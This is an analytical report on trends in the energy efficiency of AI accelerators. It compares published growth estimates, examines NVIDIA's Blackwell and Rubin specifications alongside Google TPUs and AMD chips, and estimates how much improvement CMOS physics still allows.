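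| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency growth per year | Fall in energy per operation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, wider set | 32-bit, 43 chips, 2010–2023 | 26% (23–29%) | 21% |
| Pilz and colleagues | 16-bit, 57 leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 34% (25–43%) | 25% |
| Epoch AI, leading chips | 16-bit tensor cores, nine widely used chips | 40% (30–60%) | 29% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 16-bit, data-centre GPUs since 2016 | 45% | 31% |
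| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit, 18 top NVIDIA GPUs, 2007–2025 | 55% | 36% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Lowest precision each GPU supports | 72% | 42% |

The white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI attributes the gap between 26% and 40% to the choice of chips, because the larger set behind the 26% is less selective and the leading chips may be improving faster. That is probably part of the reason, but the 26% is also a 32-bit figure, so it leaves out tensor cores and short formats, which together brought most of the gains described above. The most efficient chip in that set is NVIDIA's L40, which does 302 billion 32-bit operations per joule. The H100 does about 96 billion, so by this measure the chip that became the standard for training AI is about a third as efficient as a card with extra circuits for graphics. EPRI's baseline of 33% a year is an average of the 26% and the 40%, so it mixes a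 32-bit trend with a 16-bit one.

Much of the spread among the 16-bit estimates comes from their different starting dates. Zheng and colleagues begin with the P100, so their fit includes the jump to tensor cores. Pilz and colleagues begin in 2019, when V100s already made up more than 90% of the computing power in their data, so their fit excludes that jump. Their estimate of 34% a year is still a little above the 28% a year between the V100 and the H100, probably because they date each system by when it began operating. Supercomputers moved from V100s to H100s in about four years, while the chips' releases were five years apart. Epoch AI's sample of nine chips is harder to place, because EPRI gives its starting date as 2019 in the text and 2016 in the chart.

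Del Sozzo and colleagues' series starts earliest, with a 2007 GPU that used about 495 picojoules for each 32-bit operation. Chips before the P100 had no 16-bit circuits, so the series uses their 32-bit speeds, which is what a programmer working in 16 bits would have got. The trend therefore includes the arrival of both 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores. Epoch AI fits separate trends for ordinary and tensor cores, but Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two belong in one series because they compete for the same space on a chip. One series seems right for a history of what buyers could get, but it is risky for a forecast because a chip maker can introduce tensor cores only once.

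The 55% corresponds to a doubling every 1.57 years, the same doubling time that Koomey found for the decades after 1946. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at these rates, because they expect diminishing returns from number formats with fewer bits and from joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU.

### Huang's law and mixed precision

The best-known claim about GPU progress is "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. The version he presented in 2024 runs from the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016 to the Blackwell B200's 20,000 trillion, a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise it for combining precisions, since the B200 figure counts 4-bit operations, including those the chip skips through sparsity. They calculate that the claim implies growth of 138% a year, based on only five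 GPUs. The fastest rate in their own data, for 16-bit speed with sparsity, was about 73%.

Dally's chart of NVIDIA's progress also mixes formats. It shows a 189-fold gain, from 21.2 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 4,000 trillion on the H100, but the H100 figure is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic. At dense 16-bit precision, the gain is 47-fold. The H100 also draws more than twice the power, so the energy per operation fell by a factor of 20.

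Dally reports that chip speed rose 5,000-fold from 2012 to 2024. He attributes a factor of about 32 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to sparsity and 2 to larger chips, which multiply to about 4,800. He puts the rise in efficiency at 1,250-fold, which implies that power quadrupled. Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, efficiency would have risen about 19-fold over the twelve years, or 28% a year.

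Shorter number formats also account for the gap between the two efficiency trends that Zheng and colleagues fit, 45% a year at 16 bits and 72% a year at the lowest precision. Over eight years, the faster trend produces four times the improvement of the slower one, which is the gain expected from moving from 16 bits to 4 if each halving doubled efficiency.

### Rated figures and small samples

All the chip-level estimates divide a peak speed by a rated power, and neither describes a chip at work. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that NVIDIA calculates peak speed from the boost clock, which a GPU can hold only briefly before it overheats. They also cite a textbook estimate that rated power is often about two-thirds of the most a chip can draw. Both figures make a chip look more efficient than it is. The trend would still be accurate if these errors stayed the same size from one generation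 to the next, but that is doubtful. Each generation has had less memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, which may have made its peak speed harder to reach.

Pilz and colleagues' figures for whole installations are a limited check on the other estimates because they are not measurements. They used the power capacity that owners reported where it was available. Otherwise they estimated it from the number and type of chips, assuming that chips take a fixed share of the computing equipment's power. They then calculated efficiency by dividing peak speed by peak power. Better cooling and power delivery contributed less than 5% a year, so nearly all of the 34% annual gain reflects newer chips, and for many systems the chip figures come from the same data sheets as the other estimates.

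These estimates rest on less data than the sample sizes suggest. The 57 supercomputers mostly contain three generations of NVIDIA chips, and Pilz and colleagues' chart shows a jump in efficiency as each one arrives. Epoch AI's leading-chip estimate is based on only nine chips and has a wide range of 30–60%. The trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues fit to 18 GPUs explains 96% of the variation, but efficiency rose about a thousandfold over the period, and a good fit over such a wide range can hide a change of pace, as it did in Koomey's data.

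A separate series for Google's chips, from Jouppi and colleagues, gives the rated performance per watt of five generations of training systems relative to TPU v2.

| Chip | Year | Relative performance per watt | The same, at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 29.3 | 14.7 |

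The 30-fold efficiency gain Google reports for Ironwood is based on 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast on the chip as 16-bit ones. Halving it gives a 15-fold gain at constant precision in eight years, or 40% a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for leading chips.

Jouppi and colleagues present their results as evidence against the "accelerator wall", the argument that after a couple of generations of specialised chips, most further gains come from better transistors. Their headline figure is a 3,600-fold rise in the speed of a whole system, but much of that comes from using 36 times as many chips. The 15-fold gain per watt is better evidence against the wall. TPU v2 already had systolic arrays and 16-bit numbers, so the gain since then came on top of those changes, and it is several times the threefold gain that Dally credits to manufacturing over an even longer period.

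Efficiency rose by only 6% between 2021 and 2023, then rose 2.8-fold over the next two years at the same precision.

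## 2024 to 2026: Blackwell, Rubin and the case for a stall

NVIDIA's chips show the reverse pattern. Their 16-bit efficiency rose by about half in 2024, when Blackwell succeeded the H100, and has barely changed since. Rubin, which went into full production in 2026, does 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per second as Blackwell but draws 1.5 to 1.9 times the power. Its efficiency improved much more in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, to roughly twice Blackwell's, so whether efficiency has stalled depends on the number format.

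### Blackwell and Rubin on one scale

NVIDIA sells Blackwell in several versions. The B200 goes into servers of eight chips. The GB200 uses the same kind of chip in a liquid-cooled rack of 72, with a higher power limit and NVIDIA's Grace processors. Blackwell Ultra, which followed in 2025, has faster 4-bit arithmetic and comes as the B300 for servers and the GB300 for racks.

The speeds in NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin datasheets are not directly comparable. The Blackwell datasheet (NVIDIA, 2026) lists sparse speeds for each chip, with a footnote that dense speeds are half as high. The Vera Rubin datasheet lists dense speeds, apart from one figure for 4-bit inference. The listed 8-bit speed rises from 10 quadrillion operations per second on the GB200 to 17.5 quadrillion on Rubin, a gain of 75%. But the GB200's dense speed is 5 quadrillion, so the gain in dense speed is 250%. Halving a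 sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one, because NVIDIA lists the GB300 at 20 quadrillion sparse 4-bit operations per second and 15 quadrillion dense.

All speeds in the table are dense and in trillions of operations per second. They agree with the figures NVIDIA publishes for whole racks. For example, NVIDIA lists the 72-chip GB300 rack at 1,080 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 15 quadrillion per chip.

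| Chip | Rated power | Speed, 16-bit | Speed, 8-bit | Speed, 4-bit | Trillion operations per joule, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 989 | 1,979 | none | 1.41 | 2.83 | none |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 9.0 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.3 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.79 | 3.57 | 10.7 |
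| Rubin at 1,800 W | 1,800 W | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 2.22 | 9.72 | 19.4 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 2,300 W | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1.74 | 7.61 | 15.2 |

At 16 bits, the GB200 was 47% more efficient than the H100. Rubin was 7% more efficient than the GB200 at Rubin's lower power setting and 17% less efficient at its higher one. At 8 bits, the GB200's gain over the H100 was also 47%, because both chips do 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed. Rubin was 133% more efficient than the GB200 at 8 bits at its lower power setting and 83% more efficient at its higher one.

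The comparison depends nearly as much on the choice of Blackwell chip as on the power setting. At 16 bits, Rubin running at 2,300 watts is 23% less efficient than the B200 but only 3% less efficient than the GB300. Verda, a cloud provider, lists the B300 at 1,100 watts. If the B300's 16-bit speed matches the B200's, it does about 2.05 trillion operations per joule, which puts it between the B200 and the GB300.

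Blackwell made its efficiency gain without a new generation of transistors, since the chip maker TSMC builds both it and the H100 on versions of the same 4-nanometre process. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, and Blackwell has more than 1,600, in two pieces that work as one chip (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). The area roughly doubled while rated power rose 1.7-fold, so a GB200 uses about 13% less power per square millimetre than an H100. Part of the gain probably comes from running more circuits, each at lower power, which reduces the energy per operation but requires more silicon.

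### Rubin's two power settings

The Vera Rubin datasheet doesn't state a rated power, but some of its performance projections assume 1,800 watts per chip. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* (Tom's Hardware, early 2026) reported, citing a note by the investment bank KeyBanc, that NVIDIA had raised the rating to 2,300 watts to keep ahead of AMD's next chip.

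*Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes one chip with two default power settings. Max-Q, at 1,800 watts, is designed for the best performance per watt, and Max-P, at 2,300 watts, gives the highest speed. NVIDIA's documentation defines the two settings in the same way. Operators can also set any limit below 2,300 watts, and several large ones have run earlier chips at reduced power because electricity was scarce.

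NVIDIA's listed speeds are maxima, so they presumably apply to the higher power setting, Max-P. Dividing them by the 1,800 watts of the lower setting, Max-Q, would then overstate the chip's efficiency. Chu and colleagues estimate that Max-P raises a rack's power by 20% and its performance by well under 20%, so Max-Q would keep more than 83% of full performance (1 ÷ 1.2). If peak speed falls in the same proportion, Rubin does between 1.85 and 2.22 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at 1,800 watts, which is between 11% fewer and 7% more than the GB200.

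Such a flat result is surprising for a chip with better transistors. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process and has 336 billion transistors, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion. But NVIDIA also raised the clock frequency by 25%, from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz. Faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, which raises the energy used each time a transistor switches. At 2,300 watts, Rubin draws 6.8 watts per billion transistors, against the GB200's 5.8. Memory and the links between chips also take a larger share of the power budget, because both carry far more data. NVIDIA apparently used much of the benefit of the new process to make the chip faster, in a market where customers' costs for land, buildings and networking also rise with the number of chips.

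Rated power is only one of the measures of power that can be used to calculate efficiency. NVIDIA rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts, its Max-P thermal design power. But in NVIDIA's inference tests, operators would have had to set aside 136 kilowatts for the rack, and power-management software cut this to 101 with no loss of output. The software cut the figure for a GB200 rack from 125 kilowatts to 90. After tuning, the Rubin rack needed only 12% more power than the GB200 rack, although its chips have almost twice the rated power. The racks ran different models, and chips that serve models spend much of their time waiting for memory, so the tests are weak evidence about the energy of arithmetic. They do show that a chip's rated power can rise much faster than its consumption.

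### Why only the short formats got wider

Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are 3.5 times the GB200's. Chu and colleagues trace this to three changes:

1.4 (224 processing blocks instead of 160) × 2 (tensor cores twice as wide) × 1.25 (faster clock) = 3.5

NVIDIA doubled the width of the tensor cores only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the other two changes together would give a 1.75-fold gain, but NVIDIA lists only 1.6, so the 16-bit circuits probably run at a clock speed about 9% lower.

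Adding multipliers for short formats takes relatively little circuitry, because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. NVIDIA's main 8-bit format has 4 significant bits and its 4-bit format has 2, so a multiplication takes 16 or 4 single-bit products, compared with 121 for FP16, which has 11 significant bits. Judging by its speeds, Blackwell has the equivalent of two 8-bit multipliers for every 16-bit one. Doubling the 8-bit multipliers would therefore add 32 products for every 121 added by doubling the 16-bit ones, or about a quarter as much multiplier circuitry. Each 16-bit operation would also need twice as many bytes as an 8-bit one.

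Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) describe how the doubling works in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, another SemiAnalysis article. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. On each step, Rubin's tensor cores can add twice as many products to each sum as Blackwell's, so a multiplication takes half as many clock cycles. The cores read more inputs per cycle but write the same number of results for a given multiplication.

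Rubin performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, down from 40 trillion on the GB200, even though it draws far more power. NVIDIA offers a faster method for 64-bit matrix multiplication that emulates 64-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores. The shift in priorities away from 64-bit speed helps explain why the H100's generation still leads the Green500.

Chu and colleagues interpret the design as a bet that most training and inference will move from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's labels fit this interpretation. In the datasheet, NVIDIA describes Rubin's dense 4-bit speed as a "training" figure, and it assumes 8-bit arithmetic in its projections for training two large language models, GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. But it still assumes 16-bit arithmetic in a projection for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

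NVIDIA also projects that Rubin could train a model of 10 trillion parameters in the same time as the GB200 with a quarter as many chips. Four GB200s are rated at 4,800 watts combined, so replacing them with one Rubin at 2,300 watts would make training about 2.1 times as energy-efficient. That is slightly more than the 1.83-fold gain in the table, and the difference could come from faster memory and links.

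Developers get Rubin's full efficiency gain only if they move nearly all of their arithmetic to short number formats. On rated figures, a 16-bit operation takes 0.48 picojoules on the GB200 and 0.57 on Rubin at 2,300 watts, while an 8-bit operation takes 0.24 on the GB200 and 0.13 on Rubin. If a tenth of a program's operations stay at 16 bits and the rest use 8, the average is 0.26 picojoules on the GB200 and 0.18 on Rubin. Rubin then does 50% more operations per joule, compared with 83% more when every operation uses 8 bits. The advantage disappears when a little over half of the operations stay at 16 bits.

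### How accurate 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic has proved

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with plus and minus signs. A neural network would lose too much accuracy if every weight in a layer had to be rounded to the same few values, so NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers its own multiplier, stored in 8 bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, a multiplier of 0.005 lets the format's largest value, 6, represent it exactly. A weight of 0.012 in the same block is then rounded to 0.010. A second multiplier, stored in 32 bits, applies to the whole matrix of weights.

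The block multipliers add half a bit to each number, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number. NVIDIA therefore says the format needs about 1.8 times less memory than 8-bit numbers.

For inference, NVIDIA reports that models in NVFP4 often come within about 1% of their 8-bit accuracy. The evidence for training is more limited, because the two training studies described earlier used models more than 300 times smaller than the 10-trillion-parameter model in NVIDIA's projection.

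Tests of both training and inference measure accuracy against 8-bit results, which shows how widely 8 bits is accepted as the baseline. Most of the published results come from NVIDIA, which has a strong interest in getting developers to switch formats. Developers will presumably find out for themselves whether a format works, since one that fails quickly results in a worse model.

Layers that must stay at higher precision, as some did in the training studies, use a disproportionate share of the energy. On Rubin at 2,300 watts, a 16-bit operation uses nearly nine times as much energy as a 4-bit one. If 10% of a program's operations need 16 bits and the rest use 4, the 16-bit operations use about half of the total energy.

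### The 50-petaflop figure

NVIDIA advertises Rubin at 50 petaflops, or 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Footnotes in NVIDIA's datasheet and on its current product page mark this as a sparse specification, and the dense figure is 35 petaflops.

The sparse figures for earlier chips assumed that developers would set half of a model's weights to zero, but few ever did, because it meant retraining the model and usually losing some accuracy. In response, Nvidia gave Blackwell Ultra 50% more dense 4-bit speed than Blackwell but the same sparse speed, and AMD dropped support for this kind of sparsity in the MI355X's short block-scaled formats.

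Rubin instead looks for values to skip while the model is running. According to Ibarra and colleagues, it works on activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers. In each group of four, the chip keeps two and drops two, and the tensor core then does the multiplication at twice the speed. Applying this to every operation would give 70 petaflops. The advertised 50 would correspond to using it for 60% of them:

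35 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2) = 50

Whether this preserves accuracy depends on what the chip drops. In February, Chu and colleagues described a feature that removes only zeros, which would not change the answer, and warned that many engineers doubted it would help much. In July, Ibarra and colleagues described a cruder rule that can also discard non-zero values. They noted that discarding half of a model's attention scores, which determine how much each earlier token counts, might do harm, and that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data.

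NVIDIA presented test results at the Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that sparse results were close to dense ones on several benchmarks and that most models need no changes. NVIDIA ran these tests itself, and the article notes that a side-by-side picture the company also showed was a single handpicked example. Until outside users have tried the feature on many models, the dense figure is the better basis for comparison.

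Comparing Rubin's speed in sparse mode with Blackwell's in dense mode inflates Rubin's progress. Rubin's 50 petaflops in sparse mode is five times the GB200's 10 petaflops in dense mode, but the like-for-like gain is 3.5 times. One of NVIDIA's charts of output per megawatt also compares Rubin in sparse mode with the B200 in dense mode.

NVIDIA's figure of 2 zettaflops (2 × 10²¹ operations per second) for a 100-megawatt site is 40,000 Rubin chips multiplied by their sparse speed of 50 petaflops. That number of chips is optimistic. At 227 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips, 100 megawatts could supply at most about 31,700 chips, even with no power left for cooling. NVIDIA reaches 40,000 by relying on software to share power among chips that aren't all busy, so they could not all run at the advertised speed at once.

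### Few bits left to remove

Rubin at 2,300 watts does 15.2 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with the H100's 1.41 trillion at 16 bits. That is an 11-fold gain in four years, and it splits into two factors:

1.23 (gain at 16 bits) × 8.75 (Rubin's 4-bit speed relative to its 16-bit speed) = 10.8

Nearly all of the gain came from shorter number formats and the extra circuits added to process them. NVIDIA introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 and 4-bit with Blackwell. Measured at the shortest format each chip supports, efficiency rose 2.9-fold from the H100 to the GB200, or 72% a year, the same rate that Zheng and colleagues fitted to GPUs since 2016. From the GB200 to Rubin it rose 1.8-fold, or 35% a year. Rubin did not introduce a shorter format for the arithmetic itself, so it lacked the gain that earlier chips got from one.

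Number formats can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. Rounding gets much worse at each step, because a 2-bit number has four possible values and a 1-bit number has two. The savings also shrink. Going from 16 bits to 8 removes about 105 of the 121 single-digit products in a multiplication, and going from 8 to 4 removes 12 more, leaving only 4. Most of the remaining energy goes into adding up the products in longer formats and moving the data, and shorter inputs reduce this energy less. Even if each halving doubled efficiency, the two together would provide a one-time fourfold gain.

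Rubin does have a 3-bit format, but it reduces memory traffic, not arithmetic. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the chip stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight 8-bit numbers. Each block of 512 weights shares one 64-bit table, which adds 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 3.125 bits. The tensor core looks up each weight as it needs it and then multiplies at 8-bit precision.

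The entries need not be evenly spaced, so software can place more of them where a block's weights cluster. But each table covers 512 weights, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how well the software chooses the entries and whether sensitive layers stay in a longer format.

For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, the new format takes about 1,094 gigabytes, compared with 1,575 for NVFP4. The weights then fit in the memory of four Rubin chips instead of six. The saving matters most when the chip uses each weight only a few times per read from memory, as when a server answers few users at once.

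If reading a byte from memory takes 30 picojoules, the new format saves about 5 picojoules per weight read compared with NVFP4. But each use of the weight takes a multiplication and an addition at 8 bits instead of 4, which adds about 0.13 picojoules on Rubin's rated figures. The extra arithmetic therefore cancels the saving after roughly 40 uses per read, so servers that handle large batches of requests would do better with NVFP4.

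### Google's and AMD's chips

Google reports the power of its chips only relative to TPU v2, so they can't go in the same table as NVIDIA's, but the changes between generations are still comparable. From TPU v5p in 2023 to Ironwood in 2025, power per chip across a full system rose about 1.8-fold, almost as much as from the GB200 to Rubin at 2,300 watts. But the TPUs' 16-bit speed rose fivefold, from 459 to 2,307 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA's rose only 1.6-fold from the GB200 to Rubin.

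Ironwood is the latest chip in the series that Jouppi and colleagues report, and its 8-bit speed is exactly twice its 16-bit speed. Google therefore enlarged the 16-bit circuits along with the 8-bit ones, at about the time NVIDIA decided not to. Some of Ironwood's efficiency gain was probably catching up, since TPU v5p had barely improved on its predecessor. Over the four years from TPU v4 to Ironwood, 16-bit efficiency tripled, or grew 32% a year.

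Jouppi and colleagues also provide a check that doesn't depend on rated power. They use measured performance per watt to estimate the carbon dioxide emitted in generating electricity for each operation that Google's chips performed in service. At the average emissions of local grids, the estimate is 712 grams per quintillion operations for TPU v5p and 195 for Ironwood, which implies a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. Rated figures give 2.8-fold if Ironwood works at 16 bits and 5.6-fold if it works at 8, so the measured gain is about what a mixture of the two would produce. The estimate for TPU v4 is 793 grams, only 11% higher than for TPU v5p, which confirms that efficiency improved little in the generation before Ironwood.

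AMD dropped sparsity from the MI355X's short number formats, which freed silicon for other uses, a choice similar to NVIDIA's. The MI355X's successor, the MI455X, is projected to draw about 1,700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. At that power, it would need about 3.5 quadrillion dense 16-bit operations per second to match the GB200's efficiency, and about 12.9 quadrillion at 8 bits to match Rubin's efficiency at full power.

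### The case for a stall and the case against

Those who see a stall can point out that the B200, a chip from 2024, is still the most efficient in the table at 16 bits, although Rubin came two years later with a finer manufacturing process and 60% more transistors. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency grew by 5% to 12% a year, compared with 28% a year from the V100 to the H100.

They can also argue that the progress at 8 bits is a one-time gain. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, while the GB200's is twice its 16-bit speed, so the ratio rose 2.19-fold. At 2,300 watts, the 8-bit gain over the GB200 is this ratio multiplied by the change at 16 bits:

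2.19 × 0.83 = 1.83

On this view, the whole improvement came from giving short formats a larger share of the arithmetic circuits. Blackwell Ultra did something similar on a smaller scale, adding 4-bit speed by cutting back 8-bit integer arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025). A chip maker can't keep doing this, because it eventually runs out of circuits to reassign. Number formats also have few bits left to remove, so the two largest sources of recent gains would be nearly exhausted.

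The counterargument is that developers are moving away from 16-bit formats, so efficiency at 16 bits has little bearing on how much electricity they will need. At 8 bits, efficiency rose 2.7- to 3.4-fold from the H100 to Rubin, or 28–36% a year. That is at least as fast as the 16-bit gains from the V100 to the H100, so a developer who has already moved to 8 bits has seen no slowdown.

The division also assumes that Rubin draws its full rated power in every number format. It may draw less when running only the narrower 16-bit circuits, in which case the table understates its 16-bit efficiency. Only power measurements in each format could show by how much.

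Rubin also improved on memory bandwidth, which peak arithmetic figures leave out. NVIDIA's current page lists 19.2 terabytes per second, lower than the 22 in the June datasheet but 2.4 times the GB200's 8. Bandwidth per rated watt rose by 25% even at 2,300 watts. At 16 bits, Rubin can do 208 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, down from 312 on the GB200, so programs that spend their time waiting for data should come closer to its peak. At 8 bits the ratio rose from 625 to 911, so some of the rated gain will be hard to reach.

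Google's Ironwood is the best evidence that the plateau in 16-bit efficiency isn't a limit of the technology. Google nearly tripled the 16-bit efficiency of its chips over the same years, and its measurements of chips in service support the rated figures. NVIDIA could presumably have made Rubin more efficient at 16 bits by widening the 16-bit circuits too, or by running the chip at a lower clock speed.

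The record up to 2026 fits the argument against a stall better than the argument for one. A stall is more plausible for the next chips, because NVIDIA has already moved to 4 bits and widened its circuits for short number formats. Another 83% gain at 8 bits would have to come mostly from lower voltages, shorter wires or memory access that uses less energy.

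## How much improvement physics still allows

AI chips can probably become another 100 times more energy efficient before they reach physical limits, though this estimate, from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), could be wrong by a factor of five or more in either direction. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's processors. If efficiency kept growing at its past rate of 40% a year, chips would reach those limits in about 15 years. The gains that chip makers have scheduled up to 2029 are slower than that, mainly because the energy needed to move data is falling more slowly than the energy needed for arithmetic.

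### The least energy a switch can use

Thermodynamics sets a floor for any computer that erases information. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, which gives it an entropy of k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the bit to 0 leaves one possible state, with zero entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit lost, and they gain it as heat. The heat is the temperature multiplied by the entropy. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, it is at least

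k_B × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

This is the Landauer limit. (Ho and colleagues give it as 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2, but the difference hardly matters next to their other uncertainties.)

Switching a logic gate in a real chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit. Part of this gap exists because bits need to be reliable. Thermal motion can knock a bit out of its state with a probability of roughly e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the height of the energy barrier that holds it there. If the barrier were only as high as the Landauer limit, that probability would be one half and the bit would be useless.

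The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. The chip would make about 60 errors a second with an energy barrier of 40 k_BT, and about one every three months with a barrier of 60 k_BT. The higher barrier is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, almost 90 times the Landauer limit.

The rest of the gap comes from engineering. Transistors need a much higher voltage than thermal noise alone would require, and they must also charge the wires attached to them. Ordinary circuits lose all of this stored energy as heat. Reversible, or adiabatic, circuits could in principle recover some of it, but chip makers would have to redesign their processors substantially to use them.

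### The 2023 model

Ho and colleagues add up the energy of the transistors and the energy of the wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They estimate a plausible range for each input in the best chip that CMOS could ever provide.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
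| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | Transistors in a multiplier, with or without overhead |
| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 pF per metre | Today's value is the upper end |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm today |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

The number of switches comes from a textbook 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch during each operation. The upper end assumes that control circuits raise the transistor count tenfold and that every transistor switches. The tenfold increase is realistic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

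Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for the transistors and the same for the wires, or 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random combinations of the inputs and got a lower central value, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because the larger of the two terms dominates the total in each draw. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

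Comparing this with the H100 requires converting it to 16 bits. Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the bit width, as it does for multipliers, so they divide by 16 and get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation below and above that estimate is about 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, close to the range of 50 to 1,000 in their summary. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same conversion and rounds the result to 3 × 10¹⁴.

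### Where the model is weak

The input ranges are mostly judgements, and the method treats every value within a range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call their allowance for correlations between the inputs crude. Their published range for wiring alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, also seems to be a mistake, because it fits their inputs only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring the voltage gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹, which looks consistent with their central value.

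The conversion between number formats is also uncertain. Rubin performs only 8.75 times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, not 16 times as many, so the model's ceiling is about 310 times the efficiency of Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic, compared with about 130 times that of the B200's 16-bit arithmetic.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a much higher floor for CMOS, around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). It cites Ho and colleagues among others, but their central value works out to 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. Rubin's rated 4-bit figure, 52 to 66 femtojoules, is already below the claimed floor.

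The model's most serious omission is memory. It counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that reaching memory requires longer ones. Its ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ therefore applies only to arithmetic and is too high for a whole chip. The model also excludes reversible, analog, optical and in-memory computing, any of which might in principle exceed that ceiling.

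### The headroom in years

The B200 performs 2.25 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and no NVIDIA chip has clearly beaten it since. The central ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁴ is 133 times higher. With steady growth, the time to reach it is

ln(133) ÷ ln(1.40) = 14.5 years

At 26% a year, Epoch AI's slower trend for 32-bit arithmetic, chips would take 21 years to reach the ceiling. Counting from the end of 2026, they would reach it around 2048, or around 2041 at the faster rate. If the ceiling were five times higher or lower, the date would move by about 5 years at the faster rate and 7 at the slower one.

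| Ceiling, 16-bit operations per joule | Improvement left | Years at 40% | Years at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10¹³ (two standard deviations low) | 5× | 5 | 7 |
| 6 × 10¹³ (one low) | 27× | 10 | 14 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ (central) | 133× | 14.5 | 21 |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁵ (one high) | 670× | 19 | 28 |
| 7.5 × 10¹⁵ (two high) | 3,300× | 24 | 35 |

If the estimated ceiling is off by a factor of 100, the date of reaching it changes by only 14 years at the faster rate. Progress would probably slow near the ceiling, so the later gains would likely take longer than the table implies.

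The rate of improvement matters at least as much as the physical limit, because a distant limit doesn't guarantee fast progress. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency rose by 5% to 12% a year. At that pace, chips would take 43 to 100 years to reach the central ceiling.

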